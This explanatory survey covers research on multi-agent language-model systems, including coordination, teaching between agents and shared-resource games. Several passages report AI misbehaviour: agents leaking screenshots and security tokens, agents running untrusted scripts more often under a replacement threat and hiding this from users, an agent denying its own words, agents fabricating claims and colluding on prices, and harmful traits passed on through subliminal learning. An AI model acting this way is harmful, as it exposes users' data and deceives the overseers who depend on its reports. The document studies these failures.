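On a machine-learning task, agents working alone averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1, or 12.7% more. The measured gain was 17.0%. Making 100 attempts instead of 10 raises the expected best score by less than one standard deviation, while working together raised the average by more than two. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so there is no other result to use if it does badly.

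Copying also makes a large team less varied. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This spreads a good idea quickly but ends the search for a better one. Scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. This evidence is weak, because Wang and colleagues ran each large team size only one to five times, and the forum index in teams this big listed only new and unread posts. They also matched agents' working time rather than tokens.

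They then tried teams in which one agent, the manager, assigned the work and the others could not communicate with each other. On a task about tracing pollution in groundwater, the best of ten such teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. But adding the manager also meant removing the forum, so the lower scores may have come from the lost contact between workers.

### When changes have to fit together

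Building software is harder to divide than searching it, because one agent's change can break another's. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same program. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both features.

On a smaller set of tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each agent adds another feature that has to work. If the features succeeded or failed independently, the success rate would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual drop was larger, which suggests that the agents also interfered with each other's work.

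The agents could send each other messages, which reduced clashing edits but did not significantly raise success. They were fairly good at agreeing who would edit which lines but worse at agreeing what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code would use. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand and attributed 42% to an agent that knew its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's work would not exist. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that renames a field while another writes code using the old name. The two changes can merge without warning. The paper proposes scheduling the work so that agents edit separate parts and merge them in a set order.

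Anthropic tested larger groups, of 10 to 80 agents, by asking each group to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. It measured how many of the proposed changes reached the main version of the code, and how much the agents worked on the same files. An agent's score for file sharing is the average fraction of its files that others wrote, with more weight given to files it mostly wrote itself. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another of the same length, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18.

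Swarms merged a smaller fraction of their changes as they grew from 10 to 80 agents, and the drop was steepest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, their swarms proposed 876 and 980 changes but left most unfinished. Agents often abandoned a change once it conflicted with another. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

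Anthropic also varied the instructions. In one prompt, it told the agents to form teams. In another, it specified the teams, such as programmers and play testers. In a third, it made one agent the "CEO" and told the rest to take assignments from it. These changes made little difference. The CEO may have done less harm than the manager in Wang and colleagues' study because these agents, unlike that manager's workers, could always use a shared forum.

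All the games were bad. They had confusing interfaces and did not run at a speed suited to people, so a high rate of merging is weak evidence that the result is any good. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, gives agents a clearer target, since its output either works or doesn't. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 Opus 4.6 agents write one, producing 100,000 lines of code in two weeks at a cost of about $20,000. The same model merged few changes in the game swarms, so the task and the size of the group matter. But the project had no single agent with the same budget for comparison, so it doesn't show that 16 were better than one.

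### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of a model may behave alike when they have the same instructions, whereas human colleagues differ. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of the 30 agents that started at the same time created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to build something impressive on its own. Over half chose either a program that simulates light rays or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures that they could have warned each other about.

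A simple calculation illustrates Anderson's warning about copies checking one another. If nine reviewers each make a mistake 10% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong in less than one in a thousand cases when their mistakes are independent, but in 10% of cases when they always make the same mistakes.

Similarity also does not guarantee cooperation, although the argument about near-twins might suggest it does. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, the agents settled on the same strategy but all defected at the same time. In its pricing game, however, they soon agreed to keep prices high.

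Some of these collisions are easy to prevent. Park and colleagues had their agents race to create numbered folders, using an operation that only one agent could complete for each number. Each agent then had to choose an approach that no other agent had already claimed. The race gives identical agents different starting points without anyone designing roles.

Agents can also become alike by copying one another. De Marzo and Castellano (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied groups choosing between two meaningless options. One agent at a time saw everybody's current choice and chose again. If *m* is the lead of one option, as a fraction of the group, the probability that the agent picks it is

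$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

where β, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 55% of agents favour one option, so that *m* is 0.1. With β = 2, the next agent picks it with a probability of about 60%. If everyone chose at that rate, the lead would roughly double, from 10 percentage points to 20. With β = 0.5, it would halve. A small lead therefore grows into a consensus only if β is above 1.

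β falls as the group gets larger. According to ScienceAlert, which reported on the version in *Science Advances*, groups could reach a consensus up to a size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still managed it with 1,000, the largest group tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers a less social explanation for the limit. Models recognised a majority of 75% to 25% perfectly in lists of any length, but had more trouble spotting a narrow one in a long list.

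These agents had no memory, no reward and no right answer to find, and did not divide any work. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks. A strong pull towards the majority may even hinder a group that needs its members to do different things.

### Facts that only one member holds

When agents divide work, each learns things the others don't know. Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study how groups make decisions when information is split up this way. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. They all know the same three good things about Ann, and each knows one equally good thing about Ben that the others don't. Each agent starts with three reasons to hire Ann and one to hire Ben, although the group together has four reasons to hire Ben.

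Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind, with 400 trials for each model. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because they did not bring out or act on what individual members knew.

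Telling agents to trust a lone colleague more would also make them easier to mislead. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied often, agents running the Sonnet models chose correctly only about 62% of the time. An agent needs to tell whether a colleague's unusual report is a discovery, a mistake or a lie, which is easier if it can check the evidence.

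### Groups left to run

The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, is a longer-running example. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village began with four agents and grew to 27, which use different models and run for eight hours a day. The agents have their own computers, a group chat and shared documents, and they pursue each goal for one to three weeks.

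The agents often made work for one another. They were asked to think of uses for a tool that let them hire people. Within five minutes, they had turned a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made some sense given the one before. They also wrote onboarding guides but didn't point new agents to them. Kozobarich describes a similar result from the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents expanded a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words and spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

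The agents also relied on agreement instead of evidence. During a game with secret saboteurs, one agent announced in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but the group still doubted its own records. In a project on poverty, the agents turned a polite rejection from a charity into a claim that the charity was using their software to check more than 100 million people. A mistake like this can spread further in a group than it would with a single agent, because other agents repeat it in their own messages and notes. The Village has no control group, and its organisers keep changing the goals and adding agents, so it can't show how common such failures are.

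A 50-agent colony in Minecraft had similar trouble within three hours. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave the colony the goal in the headline and ran every agent on GPT-6.1 Sol. Zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, and the colony abandoned many of its early tasks. The survivors became cautious and bureaucratic. Four of them spent 11 minutes each, or 44 minutes of agent time, appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to put one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. The test was informal and used one model, and without a smaller colony for comparison, it can't show whether ten agents would have wasted less time.

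## How agents teach one another and hand work on

An agent that works out how to do a job loses what it learned unless its harness saves it, and other agents benefit only if the lesson reaches them. Agents pass on what they have learned through four main channels.

| Channel | What passes | What is lost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in conversation | An answer to the question at hand | Whatever neither side thought to bring up | Until it drops out of the student's prompt, unless the harness saves it |
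| Written skills in a shared library | A general procedure | The details of the cases behind it | Until somebody edits or deletes it |
| Records left for a successor | What is done, what failed and what comes next | Whatever the writer left out as obvious | As long as the file exists and somebody opens it |
| Training on another agent's output | Habits, stored in the numbers that make up the model | The reasons for the habits, and any easy way to inspect them | Until a developer retrains or replaces the model |

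Agents can talk and write files on their own, but it is normally a developer who trains one model on another's output.

### Advice that fits the student

Useful advice depends on what the student doesn't know. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take this into account. In the task, a simulated learner walks down a map from stop to stop and collects the points marked at each one. The learner knows only some of the links between stops and takes the best route it knows. The teacher sees the whole map and one of the learner's walks, and can reveal a single link.

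An ideal teacher works backwards from the walk to what the learner probably knows. If *K* is a set of links that the learner might know, *w* is the walk and *V*(*K*) is the most points the learner can collect with that knowledge, the value of revealing link *x* is

$$U(x) = \sum_{K} P(K \mid w)\,\bigl[V(K \cup \{x\}) - V(K)\bigr]$$

Suppose one link would add 6 points but, judging from the walk, has only a 10% chance of being new to the learner. Revealing it would add 0.6 points on average. Revealing a link that would add 3 points and has an 80% chance of being new would add 2.4 on average. A teacher using a simpler method could ignore the learner and reveal whichever link joins the stops with the most points.

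The researchers ran each model through 40 maps, typically 30 to 40 times, and checked which method best predicted its choices. The ideal teacher's method was the best predictor for most models. People who did the same task in an earlier study were more divided. One group reasoned about the learner, while a lower-scoring group used simpler rules.

Some models then had to mark three links that the learner probably didn't know before choosing one to teach. This exercise had improved people's teaching, even after it ended. The models marked sensible links, but their later teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Telling an agent to think about the student first may therefore do little to improve its advice.

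These results show that most models choose as if they had worked out what the learner knows, but they don't show how the models reach their choices. The learners were also perfect planners, unlike any language model, and each had only one lesson.

### A teacher that writes skills and leaves

A skill is a short written procedure that a harness can add to an agent's prompt. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Teaching the Harness*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write skills for a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The weaker model's harness allowed at most ten cycles of tool calls per task, so the model could run out of cycles before finishing a task it was otherwise able to do.

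In each of four rounds, the student tried a batch of tasks, and the teacher recorded guesses about why it failed. The teacher tested those guesses, for example by giving the student inventories of different sizes to see when it ran out of actions. It then proposed up to three skills per round. A skill entered the library only if the student did better with it than without it on one to four trial tasks. For comparison, an ordinary teacher also saw the student's failures, and its skills had to pass the same trials, but it kept no description of the student and didn't test its guesses.

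| Tasks completed | No skills | Ordinary teacher | Teacher that models its student |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 75.0% | 81.0% | 86.5% |
| Command line | 53.1% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| Restocking an inventory | 70.8% | 76.0% | 86.5% |
| Arithmetic | 80.2% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| Python code | 92.7% | 87.5% | 94.8% |
| Linked file operations | 78.1% | 92.7% | 94.8% |

The teacher that modelled its student did better than the ordinary teacher in all four runs, but its lead ranged from 10 percentage points to 0.8 (one extra success in 120 attempts).

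The clearest example of its advantage involved smaller models. A Qwen3-14B teacher found that its student, Qwen3-8B, could restock two items but failed with five or more. The teacher taught it to look up all the stock in one query. The student then completed 91.7% of inventory tasks, compared with 8.3% without skills. It completed none under the ordinary teacher's plan, which had it check items one at a time.

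A skill library written for one student was less useful to another. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash swapped libraries, DeepSeek's score fell from 93.3% to 83.3%, still above the 79.2% it scored without skills. Gemini's fell from 93.3% to 90.0%. When Liu and Wu deliberately gave teachers false descriptions of the student, none of the 48 skills those teachers proposed passed the trials.

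After the teacher left, the saved libraries still raised DeepSeek's score by an average of 5.6 to 11.1 percentage points, depending on how the harness delivered the skills. A poor delivery method could cancel the benefit. Qwen3-8B never picked a skill from a menu in 120 attempts, but it gained 15 points when the harness put skills directly in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B gained 8.3 points when it chose its own skills but lost 14.2 when it received the whole library.

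A better teacher may also add little to what a student could have written for itself. In a separate comparison, skills written by the student's own model raised its score by 9.7 points. Replacing them with Sonnet 5's skills added another 1.4 points, or one more success in 72 attempts. The weakest students couldn't use the skills at all. Strong students, which already completed nearly 90% of the tasks, gained at most five points.

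### Pooling experience from unlike agents

Agents can learn from a shared library without a teacher. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns every finished task into a short note marked as a success or a failure. A failure note describes the strategy that failed or a check that the agent should have made. Each agent keeps a detailed version for itself. The shared version leaves out the task, the final answer and the full record of steps. Leaving these out makes the note more widely useful, but a reader can't check the lesson against what happened.

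Different agents may describe the same lesson in different words, so for each new note, the system searches for older notes with the same label and a similar meaning. If one matches, the system merges the two. If several match about equally well, it keeps the new note separate to avoid combining different lessons.

The system also records how often agents succeed when a note is in their prompt. It scores a note for a particular agent as

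$$s = \frac{z + \kappa q}{n + \kappa}$$

where *n* is how many times this agent has used the note, *z* is how many of those tasks it completed, *q* is roughly the success rate of the other agents, and κ sets how much their results count. Suppose the others succeed 80% of the time and κ is 4. An agent that has never used the note starts with a score of 0.8. If it then uses the note four times and succeeds once, the score falls to (1 + 3.2)/8, or about 0.53. The agent can thus learn from the others without having to trust them forever.

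On 301 questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna answered 52.2% correctly with the XferAgent memory system and 48.2% with no memory. With five other memory systems they scored between 41.9% and 47.5%, so memory often made them less accurate. Agents using XferAgent scored 46.8% with only their own notes and 50.8% with only shared notes. The paper concludes that an agent's own experience contributed more, but these figures suggest the shared notes did.

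The gain over having no memory is 12 more correct answers, and some of it may be luck. When Li and colleagues changed two settings in a 45-question test, accuracy moved by up to 11 percentage points even though the system selected the same notes. Results from the larger test should vary less, but a gain of four points is still uncertain.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues mixed agents with two harnesses. Accuracy rose from 40.4% with two agents to 55.0% with eight. However, each agent added notes from 20 questions, so a single agent that had worked through the same total number of questions might have done equally well.

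### Records that outlive their writers

The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) live on a grid, need food for energy and have a fixed maximum lifespan, so they can't count on a teacher staying alive. Each agent's only private memory is a short text it writes for itself at each step. An agent can talk to others nearby and spend energy to create an offspring that inherits a slightly changed version of its personality.

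An agent can also leave an artefact, a named piece of text that lasts as long as its writer chooses, possibly forever. Any agent that enters the same square reads the text and can change, take or destroy it.

In one case, an agent left path markers that other agents used to find their way and gather food. In another, records of first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy and a master plan that used maps of food.

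Artefacts could also preserve orders. Late in one run, an artefact contained an order for all agents to report to a particular square or face "decisive action". Other artefacts contained calls for free collaboration, and a later one contained a threat to punish unauthorized collaboration.

A separate language model inferred which artefacts descended from which. Some of these links may be wrong, because agents running the same model could write similar protocols without having read the earlier ones. Leaving an artefact counts as mentorship only if it makes a later agent more capable. Researchers could test this by erasing the artefacts in some runs and comparing how well the next generation does.

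### Why an agent would teach

Suppose a mentor uses 20,000 tokens to teach a student, who then uses 3,000 fewer tokens on every later task. After seven tasks, the group has saved more tokens than the teaching used. But if the mentor receives only one fifth of the saving, or 600 tokens per task, it doesn't recover its 20,000 tokens until the student has completed 34 tasks.

| Later tasks by the student | Net gain to the group, in tokens | Net gain to the mentor, in tokens |
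|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5,000 | −17,000 |
| 7 | 1,000 | −15,800 |
| 20 | 40,000 | −8,000 |
| 34 | 82,000 | 400 |

If the student will do between 7 and 33 more tasks, the group gains from the lesson but a mentor that optimizes only for its own budget won't give it, which is the same problem as in the public goods game.

The value of teaching also depends on how long the student is likely to keep working. If each task has a chance δ of being followed by another, the student will do 1/(1 − δ) tasks on average. The group should expect to gain from the teaching when δ is above 0.85, but the mentor should expect to gain only when δ is above 0.97. A mentor therefore has little reason to teach an agent that the operator may soon shut down.

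A written skill can change this calculation. If ten agents use the same skill and the mentor gets a fifth of all their savings, the mentor recovers its 20,000 tokens after each agent has done four tasks. An agent near the end of its run also has little to lose by passing on its work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents did so as its computing budget ran down.

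Competition can discourage teaching. In a market such as Economy of Minds, where agents bid for the right to act, a mentor that trains a capable student may lose work to it. The mentor's best strategy could be to keep the skill to itself and sell the results.

A language-model agent may help others without reasoning like this, simply because its prompt or training favours helping or because it treats the group's success as its goal. But copies of the same model defected against one another in the prisoner's dilemma results, so it isn't safe to assume that agents will help.

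No study seems to have tested voluntary mentorship between long-lived agents. Liu and Wu assigned the teacher its job, Harootonian and colleagues told the models to help, and Li and colleagues' system collected notes automatically. *TerraLingua* comes closest because its agents could choose whether to write, but its examples of reused artefacts don't show what the writers gave up or how much their readers improved. A proper test would give each agent its own budget and a lasting memory, let it choose between working and teaching, and follow the students long enough to see whether the lessons helped.

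### Bad habits and hidden traits

The channels agents use to share useful lessons can also spread mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes a workaround that became a habit. Developers had asked coding agents to prove that changes to a user interface worked. The agents worked from a command line, but GitHub, a website for sharing code, accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser. Some agents therefore posted screenshots in public folders. The security firm Glow Labs found such screenshots from more than 300 organizations. Some showed customers' billing records.

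At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. It is unclear how many of them learned it from another agent. In a test with Claude Opus 5, an agent invented much the same workaround without being taught it. But once an agent has saved the method as a skill, it can use it without facing the original problem or reconsidering the risk. An exploit also spread through a library shared by Google DeepMind's agents.

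Training one model on another's output can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. These are harder to catch than a bad skill, which someone can read and delete. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and then trained another copy of the model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. A model with harmful tendencies also passed some of them on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

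The explanation depends on the two models starting with nearly the same internal numbers. Training one to imitate the other on any subject then tends to make it more like the other in general. Cloud and colleagues proved this for a single, sufficiently small training step. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and it did not appear when a model only read the lists in its prompt.

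The follow-up paper *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the effect to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Hiding those tokens during training largely removed the effect, and rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. The effect therefore poses little risk to agents that only read one another's notes. The risk is greater for a developer who trains a model on the best work of a swarm of its copies, because the copies may share a trait that doesn't appear in that work.

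### Offers of help that are traps

A newcomer that needs help is also easy to exploit. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports on a trial by the technology company AE Studio. Nine coding agents, each running a different model, had to repair a pricing service while keeping a security token secret. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents offered the solution only to newcomers that handed over the token and ran a setup script.

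In 181 trials, the coding agents gave away the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. When AE Studio told the agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat.

The agents seldom told their users what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that gave away the token, 8 told their users unprompted and all 43 admitted it when questioned. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 told their users unprompted and 109 admitted it when questioned. These counts are too large to come only from the 181 trials, so they probably include other runs.

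HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports 49 further runs in which the task didn't mention the forum. The agents still opened it in 80% of these runs and signed up in 59%, though only three gave away the token and five ran the script.

The experiment was an internal hackathon, and the averages hide large differences between models. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. Content filters cut short the trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 15% figure therefore depends heavily on which models AE Studio chose, but the comparison with an ordinary forum suggests that the demands caused most of the leaks.

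### Deciding what a group remembers

One response to these problems is to control what enters shared memory. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) proposes four separate stores. Each agent has a private memory for knowledge and habits that suit its role. A project memory holds the current state of a job, and an archive keeps old material for reference. Lessons that should affect the whole group go into a shared institutional memory, which has the strictest rules.

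An agent that wants to add a lesson to the group's shared record has to provide evidence. A person or an agreed process then accepts the lesson, rejects it or asks for a revision. The record shows who wrote the lesson, what supported it and who approved it. If the lesson later proves wrong, a correction replaces it, but the old version remains visible so that the group can learn from the mistake.

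Keeping some memories private can also keep agents from thinking alike. If a reviewer and a programmer absorb all the same lessons, they may miss the same errors. But agents that share too little keep repeating one another's mistakes.

Cuadros and colleagues call their architecture "a design hypothesis rather than a proof of optimality". Their evidence comes from one running system with 12 recorded events and eight approved principles. Before they introduced the rules, three plausible but false entries had stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. After the rules were in place, an agent fabricated something, and the operator approved a new rule about when agents should abstain. These cases illustrate how the process works, but without a comparison group they don't show that it reduces errors.

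Automatic trials like those in *Teaching the Harness* take less human effort, but they check only whether a skill helps the student finish its task. The skill for posting screenshots in public folders could pass such a trial because it gets the screenshots to the reviewer. A person might notice that everyone else can see them too. But one person can't examine every lesson from a thousand agents, and even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with a list of numbers that passes a preference for owls from one agent to another.

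## How agents share a common pool of resources

A common-pool resource is a stock that everyone can draw on and that runs out if they draw too much. A shared budget of tokens or dollars is an example, because whatever one agent spends is gone for all the others, unlike a note in a shared library, which is still there after an agent reads it. A cooperative with such a stock has to keep it from running out and decide who contributes, who gets what comes out, and who belongs.

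Experiments with language-model agents have mostly tested whether agents limit what they take from a common pool, and less often whether they contribute to it or share with one another. The experimenter usually fixes the rules and the membership. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that in GovSim, the simulation much of this work builds on, every agent has the same role and the same right to take. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) added elected leaders. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) went further and let agents vote on shared money and on who could stay. Ownership has received the least attention. In these simulations, a fish belongs to whoever catches it, and no agent can hold or sell a share in the lake.

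### A lake with 100 tons of fish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simulation GovSim. In its best-known setting, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently.

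| Each agent tries to take | Stock in month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total per agent over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 12 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If five agents each take 10 tons a month from a lake that starts with 100, the remaining 50 tons double to 100 and the stock never runs out. If they each take 12 tons, 40 tons remain after the first month and double to 80, then 20 remain after the second and double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but the lake has only 40. They could still have saved the stock in the second month by taking 6 tons each, which would have left 50 tons to double back to 100.

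One greedy agent can do the same damage. If it takes 20 tons a month while the others take 10 each, the total is again 60 and the fish stock collapses in the third month. The greedy agent ends with just under 50 tons, more than the others but far less than the 120 it would have caught by showing restraint. An agent that plans ahead therefore has a selfish reason to hold back, unless it expects the others to empty the lake anyway.

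Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested harvested too much to sustain the shared resource. The models are all old now, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Each model had 15 runs, five each in the fishery, a pasture and a polluted river, which all used the same arithmetic. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for 12 months in 8 of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6, but many models never did. Several ended with exactly 20 tons per agent, the amount agents get if they empty the lake in the first month.

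Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. The resource also lasted longer when the prompt described to each agent what would happen if everyone took as much as that agent was about to take. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves this large hint out of its own version of GovSim because it includes reasoning the agents would otherwise need to do themselves.

Agreements among GPT-4o agents were fragile. Piatti and colleagues gave four agents three months to settle down, then added a fifth that cared only about its own profit and hadn't seen the earlier months. The resource then survived in 5 of 15 runs, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 tons to 34.8. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a lot at first and then cut back after the others talked to it.

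Sharing the lake doesn't require much intelligence. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained a simple learning program, with no language model, on a rebuilt version of the fishery. The program needs only a table with 11 possible states of the lake, and its agents each took 10 tons a month for all 12 months.

### Voting on money and members

Rehm's fishery gives a rough idea of how later models do. He tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. Every agent needed 7 units of fish a round and dropped out for good if its catch and savings didn't cover that. With a full lake, each group's five agents could safely take 50 units a round and needed only 35. Only 29 of the 40 groups still had an active agent at the end of round 12, and in 21 no agent starved. These figures are hard to compare with those for GPT-4o because these agents had to eat, but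 they don't suggest that the problem has gone away.

In other runs, the agents could make laws. An agent wrote a law as a short computer program, a checker tested it on a copy of the world, and the group voted. A law that passed took effect automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, move money between the agents and a common treasury, or remove a member. With these powers, 30 of 40 groups avoided starvation, compared with 21 without them. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made.

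Self-government helped much less when the lake shrank. In the harshest setting, the lake's capacity fell to 56 units, so the agents could safely take 28 a round, enough to feed four agents but not five. Only one of 40 groups with law-making powers avoided starvation, and no group without those powers did. Agents often proposed laws to remove somebody, but when a test run showed which agent would be removed, groups passed only 1.6% of these laws across all settings.

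Rehm then gave some groups a treasury of 100 units at the start. The lake was at most 7 units short each round, or 84 over the whole game, so the treasury could have covered the full shortfall. The agents still had to pass a law to pay the money out. Eleven of the 40 groups avoided starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. This was the closest these experiments came to a working cooperative, but Rehm had supplied the money, and most groups failed despite having enough of it.

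### Draining a reserve that the same agents need later

A group can run out of a shared resource because there was never enough, or because it used too much too soon. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these causes by calculating how well a group could have done.

Four copies of one model each managed the electricity of a household with a solar-style daytime surplus. Each household needed 10 kWh at night and had 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so the four together were 11 kWh short. Each agent could draw from a shared reserve, switch off some of its household's demand, or give part of its surplus to the reserve. The grid supplied anything still missing. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what the others took. The prompt told each agent to keep its own service going and warned that heavy use of the reserve could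 hurt everyone later, but didn't tell it to preserve the reserve.

If the reserve holds *S* and its capacity is *K*, it regrows each day by

$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where *r* sets the speed. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full. With a capacity of 60 kWh and *r* at 0.611, the scarcest of the main settings, a half-full reserve regains about 9.2 kWh a day and a quarter-full one only 6.9. Demand of 11 kWh is thus 20% more than the reserve can ever replace, and each shortfall makes the next one worse. But the gap is small. If every household switched off about half a kilowatt-hour of its ten, the reserve could stay half full, leaving aside some wear on its capacity.

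The researchers calculated two benchmarks. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to get the best service for the group. In the second, known as open access, each household chooses the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. Both count future losses at a discount, so that household *i* tries to maximise

$$U_i = -\sum_t \gamma^t\left(f_{i,t} + \tfrac{1}{2}c_{i,t}\right)$$

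and the planner maximises the sum over all households. Here *f* is the electricity bought from the grid, *c* is the demand switched off, and γ is the weight on the future. At a γ of 0.95, a loss ten rounds away counts for about 60% of a loss today. At 0.90 it counts for about 35%.

The table shows how far the reserve fell below half its capacity, as a proportion averaged over the game. Zero means the reserve never ended a night below half capacity.

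| | Demand at 80% of peak regrowth | 100% | 110% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Open access, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Open access, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models preserved the reserve when there were enough resources and drained it when there weren't. Their results resemble those of selfish households that care less about the future. Selfish households that care enough about the future also preserve the reserve, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the models' behavior.

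Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the overuse self-defeating because the agents that drained the reserve later needed it themselves. In the scarcest setting, agents emptied it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs, and they had to buy at least 93% of their grid electricity in the second half of the game. But the harm was modest. The average group bought between 17 and 40 kWh, depending on the model, out of a total night-time demand of 960 kWh. This comparison leaves out the demand that agents switched off.

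The comparison also can't show that the models are impatient, because agents that misunderstood how the reserve regrows, or that couldn't coordinate without talking, could have produced the same pattern. The benchmarks are approximate because they cover only policies that use fixed fractions of the surplus, the demand and the reserve.

### When every token costs energy

Language-model agents use up a resource just by thinking about how to share it. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built this into a simulation in which an agent pays energy for every token it writes and shuts down when it has none left. The cost of a reply is

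$$C = 0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the size of the model in billions of parameters, the numbers that make up the model. A reply of 1,000 tokens costs a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units and a 9-billion-parameter model 45. Agents earn 200 to 800 units by answering exam questions correctly, and split the reward if several answer the same one. They can also donate energy, which is the only way to revive an agent that has shut down.

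Five agents, three small and two larger, played for up to 30 rounds. In one setting each agent was prompted to maximise its own energy, and in the other to maximise the group's total energy.

| Average rounds active | Individual goal | Collective goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 |
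| All five added together | 109.2 | 112.2 |

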